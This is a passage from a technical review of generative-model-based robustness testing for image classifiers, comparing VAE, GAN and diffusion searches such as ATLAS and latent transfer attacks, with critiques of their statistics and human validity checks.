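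The VAE's percentages for ImageNet mean little. For "teddy bear" at the larger step, people considered all 14 misclassified images valid and saw a teddy bear in nine of them, or 64 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 87 per cent, which includes the diffusion model's 56 per cent. The sample is also not random, because it includes only the images that the VAE reproduced well enough for the classifier to recognise. The other 86 starting images produced no test.

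The GAN for ImageNet was BigGAN, which takes a class label as input. It made 71 valid images for "teddy bear", but people saw a teddy bear in only 23 of them. Giving the generator a label therefore does not ensure that the images a search produces still show that class. The diffusion model did better on both classes, but Maryam and colleagues had fine-tuned it separately for each, so each version had to learn only one kind of object.

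### What a label would add to a VAE

On MNIST, the GAN, which received the label, kept it in 63 per cent of its valid images (42 of 67), while the VAE, which did not receive it, kept it in 49 per cent (36 of 73). The difference was not statistically significant, and it cannot be attributed to conditioning alone. The generators also had different networks, training objectives and latent dimensions, and the VAE searches started from encoded test images while the GAN searches started from random latent vectors. On CIFAR-10, the VAE kept the label more often, in four out of 12 images compared with five out of 22 for the GAN.

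The study therefore compares unconditional VAEs with conditional GANs and does not measure what a label adds to a VAE. An experiment could measure this directly by training two VAEs with the same layers, latent dimension and images, and giving the label to only one of them. For both models, the same genetic search would start from the codes of the same test images, with the same query budget. The CVAE's label y would stay fixed throughout. The two models may spread their codes differently, so the step size should be scaled to each model's spread.

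Before the search, the evaluator would decode some latent vectors with each of the ten labels to check that the CVAE uses its label input. After the search, people who did not know which model had made each image would name its class. The evaluator would include real images to measure how often people misread ordinary ones. The evaluator would also run CVAE searches from random latent vectors to separate the effect of the label from the effect of starting with a real image.

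The sample would need about 200 valid failures from each model to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 49 and 63 per cent. Maryam and colleagues had roughly 70. The main result should be the number of confirmed failures per starting image and per query, not just the share of images that keep their label. Holding the label fixed might raise that share while making failures much harder to find. The results in Byun's thesis suggest this could happen, since the CVAE search produced almost no failures, while the plain VAE produced many, most of them false.

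### Human checks in 2025 and 2026

Later human studies have mostly examined other generators. Merabishvili and colleagues asked two assessors whether each image from a class-conditional GAN was a valid example of its class, which tests validity and label preservation together. The assessors accepted only 11 of 25 images on MNIST and 13 of 25 on CIFAR-10, although every image had already passed an automatic check of its similarity to the starting image.

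Moving the latent codes 40 per cent of the way towards their average, a technique called truncation, raised these numbers to 20 and 17. On MNIST, the average perceptual distance between the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152, so the gain in validity came with some loss of variety. Stronger truncation did not help further on either dataset. With 25 images per setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

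*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) measures realism, label preservation and ambiguity separately. Its ambiguity score is the share of images for which people answer "unsure", which keeps those images in the results. People rated its images up to 90 per cent more realistic than those from existing methods, including the diffusion search of Maryam and colleagues. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so it is not a black-box attack.

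*DILLEMA* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to edit real ImageNet photographs, reports a much more favourable figure. People confirmed the original label in 299 of 300 edited images. But these were a random sample of all the edited images, including those the classifier got right. Maryam and colleagues showed people only failures, where images that no longer match their original label are more common.

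Some researchers have tried to reduce the human work. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) trains a validator through active learning, in which people label only selected images. *SafeFix* (2025) uses vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to check whether each generated image still shows its original class, and discards those that fail.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) reports how often an automatic check of this kind is wrong. Seven people and an object detector judged 699 generated images, and the detector agreed with the people on 521 (75 per cent). It rejected 99 images in which people saw the intended object and passed 79 in which they did not. The first kind of error discards usable tests. The second is more serious in a robustness test, because a classifier that correctly reports that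 the object is absent would be marked wrong.

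## Larger generators and whole regions of failure, 2025 and 2026

A person who checks a single generated failure can tell whether the image is a fair test of the classifier, but not whether the error is rare or the classifier gets many similar images wrong. A search that stops at the first failure provides only that one image, and repeating the search may keep leading to the same part of the latent space.

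Gibson and colleagues built ATLAS (Adaptive Trust-Region for Latent Adversarial Search, October 2026) to find a varied set of failures within a single query budget. It searches the latent space of a fixed class-conditional GAN, as Song and colleagues did in 2018, but without using the classifier's gradients.

### Predicting the classifier's score across the latent space

ATLAS looks for images of one class, y, that the classifier assigns to another chosen class, t. It gives each latent vector the score

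v(z) = (logit for t) − (highest logit for any other class),

where the logits are the raw outputs that the classifier turns into probabilities. The image is a failure if v(z) is zero or more, so the search looks for high values, whereas a search guided by the margin looks for low ones. Access to the probabilities is enough to calculate v, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the classifier gives 0.6 to the target class 9 and 0.3 to class 4, its next choice, v is ln 2, or 0.69.

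For each pair of classes, the failures form a set in the latent space, {z : v(z) ≥ 0}. Most attacks look for one point in this set, but ATLAS tries to learn the outline of the set and fill it with examples. With only a few hundred queries, it has to predict v at vectors it has not tried, and it does so with a Gaussian process. This statistical model returns an estimate μ of the score at any z and a standard deviation σ that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The scores of nearby vectors influence μ most, and σ grows with distance from the vectors already tried. If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the probability of a failure at z is about 98 per cent. (Gibson and colleagues call this model a surrogate, but it predicts scores from latent vectors and is not a substitute classifier.)

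The method runs as follows.

1. Draw some latent vectors uniformly from the allowed region, submit their images and set the results aside.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the other results so far.
3. Compare its predictions with the results set aside, and fit another Gaussian process to the errors. Subtract the predicted error from every estimate.
4. Use the corrected model to choose the centres of several boxes in the latent space.
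5. Choose latent vectors inside each box, decode them and submit the images.
6. Add these results to the data and return to step 2 until the queries run out.

Step 3 can change which vectors count as probable failures. Suppose the model predicts −0.2 for some z, but its predictions for the set-aside vectors in that area were about 0.5 too low. The corrected estimate is about 0.3, so z now counts as a probable failure. Each box also has its own model. ATLAS corrects this model without further queries by leaving out one of the box's results at a time and predicting it from the others.

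Gibson and colleagues tested the correction on mathematical functions whose failures were known and made up 5 per cent of the domain. On one function of 100 variables, the uncorrected model recognised 0.2 per cent of the failures. Setting aside 50 of the 650 queries as a check set raised this to 20.3 per cent. But on another function, a check set of 375 queries left too few for the search, and the model recognised only 1.5 per cent of the failures.

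### Boundary and interior boxes

The boxes in step 4 are of two kinds. Boundary boxes lie where the model is unsure whether images fail, and queries there improve the outline of the set. Interior boxes lie where failures are likely, and queries there collect examples. Leaving out a term that keeps the centres apart, ATLAS chooses the centres by maximising

boundary: cβσ − |μ|

interior: βσ + βσP(1 − P) + wP,

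where P is the probability of a failure according to the model, and c, β and w are weights. The table applies both formulas to three invented latent vectors, using the default weights from the tests on functions (c = 2, β = 1.96, w = 40).

| Latent vector | μ | σ | P | Boundary value | Interior value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.86 | 24.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 41.0 |
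| C | −3.0 | 0.5 | 0.00 | −1.04 | 1.0 |

A boundary box would go to A and an interior box to B. Neither would go to C, where the model is confident that the classifier is right.

Using only one kind of box worked badly on some functions. On the 100-variable function where correction had helped a lot, boundary boxes alone produced failures in 1.5 per cent of queries. Interior boxes alone produced failures in 90.9 per cent, but the resulting model recognised only 0.6 per cent of the whole set. An equal mix produced failures in half of the queries, and its model recognised 18.7 per cent of the set.

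The boxes are less local than they sound. In the 50-variable tests, each held a tenth of the domain's volume, and a cube of that volume spans about 95 per cent of each coordinate's range.

### Results with 650 queries

For their image experiments, Gibson and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST and a BigGAN on CIFAR-10, each taking a latent vector of 32 numbers and a class label. For ImageNet they used an existing BigGAN. They tested five classifiers, two of them adversarially trained. For each classifier they used 20 pairs of intended and wrong classes, with 650 queries per pair.

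They compared ATLAS with uniform random sampling and with three attacks that use the classifier's scores. NES estimates a gradient from how the score changes in random directions. SignHunter pushes blocks of coordinates up or down and keeps the changes that raise the score. BayesOpt also fits Gaussian processes but stops at its first failure, so the table leaves it out. Each cell gives the share of pairs for which the method found at least one failure, followed by the average number of failures per pair.

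| Classifier under test | ATLAS | NES | SignHunter | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95%, 174 | 75%, 226 | 100%, 255 | 26%, 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95%, 72 | 65%, 94 | 100%, 257 | 60%, 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 100%, 203 | 95%, 283 | 100%, 307 | 85%, 10.9 |
| ImageNet | 85%, 86 | 90%, 176 | 95%, 184 | 60%, 18.9 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 100%, 115 | 85%, 145 | 85%, 195 | 55%, 15.3 |

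(With 20 pairs, 26 per cent is impossible. Five successes in 19 pairs would give that figure.)

ATLAS found far more failures than uniform sampling but fewer than SignHunter on every classifier. On MNIST, it needed 164 queries to find its first failure, compared with 60 for SignHunter and 36 for BayesOpt. ATLAS is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who needs only one failure per pair.

The argument for ATLAS is that its failures differ more from one another. Gibson and colleagues measure clustering by dividing the average distance between a failure and its nearest neighbour by the average distance between any two failures. On MNIST, this ratio is 0.63 for ATLAS, 0.27 for SignHunter and 0.92 for uniform sampling. NES has a ratio of 0.58, but all its failures lie in a small neighbourhood, where the average distance between any two is 1.14, compared with 1.94 for ATLAS.

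SignHunter's failures are 2.99 apart on average, further than random points would be. Two points drawn uniformly from a 32-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about 2.3 apart on average. The reported distance for uniform sampling is close to this, at 2.25, so the distances appear to be in units of the box's width. An average of 2.99 then requires coordinates that are often near the two ends of their range. The generator rarely received such vectors in training, so people might reject many of SignHunter's 255 images. The other methods also searched a box, though, so they too could reach combinations of coordinates that are rare under the latent prior.

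ATLAS also covers the range from narrow to confident mistakes most evenly on four of the five classifiers, but its lead is small. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even coverage, ATLAS scores 0.86 on MNIST and SignHunter scores 0.82.

The comparison would be stronger if the other attacks had restarted from a new point after each success. Gibson and colleagues describe running NES and SignHunter to the end of the budget, but they don't mention restarts. SignHunter needed 60 queries per first success on MNIST, so with restarts it could have produced about 11 separate failures per pair. That is far fewer than 174, but an evaluator may learn as much from 11 unrelated failures as from many similar ones.

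ATLAS takes a modest amount of computing time, but more than the simpler attacks. Its slowest batch took 37 minutes, while no NES or SignHunter batch took more than two. Gibson and colleagues stopped two BayesOpt batches after about 12 hours.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

On CIFAR-10, ATLAS found nearly three times as many failures in the adversarially trained classifier as in the standard one, and uniform sampling found about twice as many. On ImageNet, ATLAS again found more failures in the adversarially trained classifier, but uniform sampling found slightly fewer.

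This fits the finding by Stutz and colleagues that a classifier's failures on realistic images are linked to its ordinary accuracy rather than its resistance to pixel changes. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifier is 54.53 per cent accurate and the standard one 76.13 per cent, so the adversarially trained one probably makes more mistakes on generated images as well. Gibson and colleagues conclude only that adversarial training did not eliminate the failure regions. Their results support this if the images show what they are meant to show.

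### A set of failures is not a failure rate

ATLAS found failures in 27 per cent of its MNIST queries, but it chose those queries to find failures, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the classifier errs. Uniform sampling found failures in about 0.18 per cent of queries, which is a better estimate of the share of the search region that fails for a typical pair of classes. The error rate on images drawn from the latent prior is a different quantity, because the prior gives more weight to a different part of the region.

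The fitted model could in principle estimate the size of the failure set without further queries. In the tests on functions of 100 variables, however, it identified only 19 to 41 per cent of the true set, and 39 to 47 per cent of the points it marked as failures were not failures.

Gibson and colleagues propose keeping the failures, the fitted model and the settings as the record of an audit, so that evaluators can repeat the test after developers change the classifier. Retesting the old failures is a quick first check, but a classifier that now gets them right may still fail elsewhere, so the evaluator would also have to run the search again.

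### What the generated images show

ATLAS has no safeguard for realism apart from the limits on z, and only the GAN's label input determines the intended class. Faults in the generator can therefore mislead the interior search. If the GAN draws clear 9s in a region where the evaluator asked for 4s, v will be high there, and ATLAS will send more queries to that region. A single such fault could add dozens of the classifier's correct answers to the list of failures.

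A varied set of failures could also reduce the number of images people have to check. The evaluator could group the failures by their latent vectors, show people a few images from each group, and keep or discard groups based on their judgments. People would still have to examine mixed groups more closely, because nearby vectors can decode to images of different classes.

Gibson and colleagues instead rely on their own interpretation of the images and report no study in which other people named the class or judged realism. They find that the MNIST and CIFAR-10 failures look like the intended class, with few or no features of the wrong one. For ImageNet, they discuss patterns in all the images, "realistic or not".

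In one pattern of failure, a classifier mistook stingrays for great white sharks. The images show a stingray in open ocean, seen from above. Gibson and colleagues infer that the classifier relies on the ocean instead of on shark features. The inference is plausible but needs a comparison, because photographs of stingrays usually show water. If the stingrays that the classifier gets right are also in open ocean, the water alone can't explain the errors. A more direct test would be to remove the water from the misclassified images and classify them again.

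In another pattern, the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier labelled images "goldfish" when they had orange colouring and flowing shapes, some of which looked like petals or feathers. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the classifier responds to petals as it does to fins. This finding may be useful to a developer, but if people see only petals in an image, the intended label may be wrong too, not just the classifier's.

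### Using a CVAE in the same search

Byun and colleagues' MNIST generator had a latent vector of 32 numbers and a label input, so it could replace the GAN in ATLAS without changing the method. A short vector is important because a Gaussian process predicts poorly from a few hundred results when vectors are long and nearly every new one is far from those already tested.

The CVAE's encoder would also let the evaluator keep the search near the latent vectors of real images, instead of drawing uniformly from a box. But with colour photographs, ATLAS might fill its set with images that the classifier gets wrong only because they are blurred. Gibson and colleagues tested only GANs, so it is unknown how many failures a CVAE would produce within 650 queries.

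### Using Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

*Latent Transfer Attack* (March 2026) uses a much larger VAE for a different purpose. Its generator is the pretrained autoencoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has no label input.

Stable Diffusion generates images with two networks. The VAE compresses images into codes and decodes them, while a diffusion model learns which codes make a sensible picture. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the code is a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, and each cell mainly describes the part of the image around it. A code drawn at random from a Gaussian would give patches that don't fit together, so the VAE alone cannot generate a new image of a requested class, such as a dog. It can encode a photograph of a dog and decode slightly different versions of it, but the class has to come from the photograph.

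The attack changes the code of a real image to raise the loss of a surrogate classifier, and never queries the target while it does so. At each of 150 steps, it averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies, so that the change survives ordinary preprocessing. It minimises

−(average surrogate loss) + 10 · (average amount by which pixel changes exceed ε),

with ε set to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Every ten steps, it also smooths the change to the code, which suppresses small artefacts.

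On 1,000 images from ImageNet, the average success rates were 89.9, 92.4 and 98.4 per cent with three surrogates. These averages include the surrogate itself, on which the attack succeeded every time. Without it, the averages are 88.7, 91.5 and 98.3 per cent, which are still high for an attack without queries. The attack also succeeded more often than earlier attacks against five defences. With the first surrogate, for example, its success rate averaged 70.8 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for the best alternative.

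Encoding and decoding the images without any attack gave an error rate of 10.2 per cent, so most of the failures come from the search rather than from poor reconstruction.

*Latent Transfer Attack* limits pixel changes only through a penalty, and its published image quality figures show that the attack exceeds the limit. The figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios, which express the average squared pixel error in decibels and are higher for smaller errors. If no pixel changed by more than 16 levels, the ratio would be at least 24.0 decibels. The paper reports 22.3, 22.0 and 18.8 for the three surrogates, which correspond to typical changes of about 20, 20 and 29 levels. The pixel attacks in the comparison scored between 24.9 and 27.8 decibels. Part of the new attack's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes.

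In a small study of how visible the changes were, eight people viewed images one at a time and said whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5 per cent of the unaltered images to be original, but only 19.0 per cent of the images from the latent attack, even though its decoder had been trained on a huge collection of images. For DiffAttack, an earlier method based on diffusion, the figure was 57.0 per cent, but its attacks succeeded much less often.

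The participants did not name the class. The class probably survives in most cases, since every image starts from a real photograph and people can recognise a dog in a visibly altered picture. But the study doesn't measure this, and it is less certain for the larger changes made with the third surrogate.

### Evolution, residuals and diffusion

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, also collected failures in large numbers with class-conditional GANs. Their evolutionary search uses the classifier's probabilities. The more successful of their two objectives maximises

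(1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − p_y),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and p_y is the probability of the intended class. An undecided image with 0.5 for the intended class and 0.5 for another scores 1.5. A confident mistake, with 0.98 for a wrong class and 0.01 for the intended one, scores only about 1.02. The objective therefore favours ambiguous images over clear errors.

The classifier mislabelled 35 per cent of the 1.5 million generated MNIST images and 75 per cent of the generated CIFAR-10 images. These shares count every image made during the search, including similar ones from later rounds, so they cannot be compared with success rates per starting image. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the images by eye, but they describe no human study. Looking at 1.5 million digits would take about 700 hours at the 1.7 seconds per digit that Byun and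 colleagues measured.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, need only the classifier's label. They use an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, without a class input, and avoid its blur by adding only the difference between two decoded images to the original:

new image = x + G(z) − G(E(x)).

If a pixel is 0.80 in the original, 0.70 in its decoded copy and 0.75 in the copy decoded after z is changed, its new value is 0.85. The decoder's error cancels out, so fine detail in the original survives. But the new image may lie outside the decoder's range, so its realism depends on how close it stays to the original.

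Khine and colleagues argue that this also gives the search up to twice as many dimensions, but their proof covers the set of differences between any two decoded images. In a single attack, E(x) is fixed, so the candidates are the decoder's range, shifted, with no more dimensions than before. The improvement in image quality doesn't depend on this argument.

After 5,000 queries against one ImageNet classifier, Khine and colleagues' images scored 0.996 on SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure with the original and gives 1 for identical images. The best pixel attack in the comparison scored 0.860. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the scores were 0.993 and 0.953, which suggests that the changes remain small there too. Khine and colleagues also used LPIPS, which compares network features of the two images, but they did not use human judges. Because the changes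 are so small, the images probably still belong to their original classes, but the method only tests images close to existing photographs and does not generate new examples.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) runs its search while a diffusion model removes noise. The attack turns a real photograph into a partly noisy latent vector, then runs the last five denoising steps with a text prompt that names the photograph's class. Before the first step and after each one, it uses up to 120 queries to the classifier to guide a small change to the latent vector. The remaining denoising steps can then blend the change into the picture.

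With at most 720 queries per image, the average accuracy of 11 classifiers fell from 89.4 to 12.1 per cent. For four adversarially trained classifiers, it fell from 83.2 to 9.6 per cent. The images altered to attack the 11 classifiers had an FID of 59.6, close to the 57.8 of the unaltered images. The strongest attack without queries reduced accuracy to 17.7 per cent, and its images had an FID of 72.0.

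Chen and colleagues lowered the accuracy further, to 6.1 per cent, by also guiding the denoising towards the classifier's second choice. This raised the FID to 67.4, and they warn that this guidance can introduce features of the competing class, so some of the classifier's new answers may be correct. Their alternative method searches for a small change to the numerical form of the original prompt. It reduced accuracy to 15.4 per cent, with an FID of 60.1, using about as many queries as the unguided attack.

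Their comparison with a label-only attack also showed that many of that attack's images returned to their original class once saved with the usual 256 brightness levels, because the attack moves images ever closer to the decision boundary. The classifier's accuracy therefore rose from 37.9 to 45.2 per cent as the attack received more queries. An evaluator should save each failure as an ordinary image file and submit it again before counting it.

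The five methods differ in what supplies the class as well as in how much the evaluator must know about the classifier.

| Study | Generator | Source of the intended class | Access to the tested classifier | Check of realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | Class-conditional GANs | Label input | Scores | Researchers' own reading of the images |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | Stable Diffusion's VAE | Real photograph | None during generation | Eight people, "original or modified" |
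| Nesmachnow and Toutouh | Class-conditional GANs | Label input | Scores | Researchers' own statement |
| Khine and colleagues | Autoencoder trained on ImageNet | Real photograph | Labels | SSIM and LPIPS |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Real photograph and class prompt | Scores | FID |
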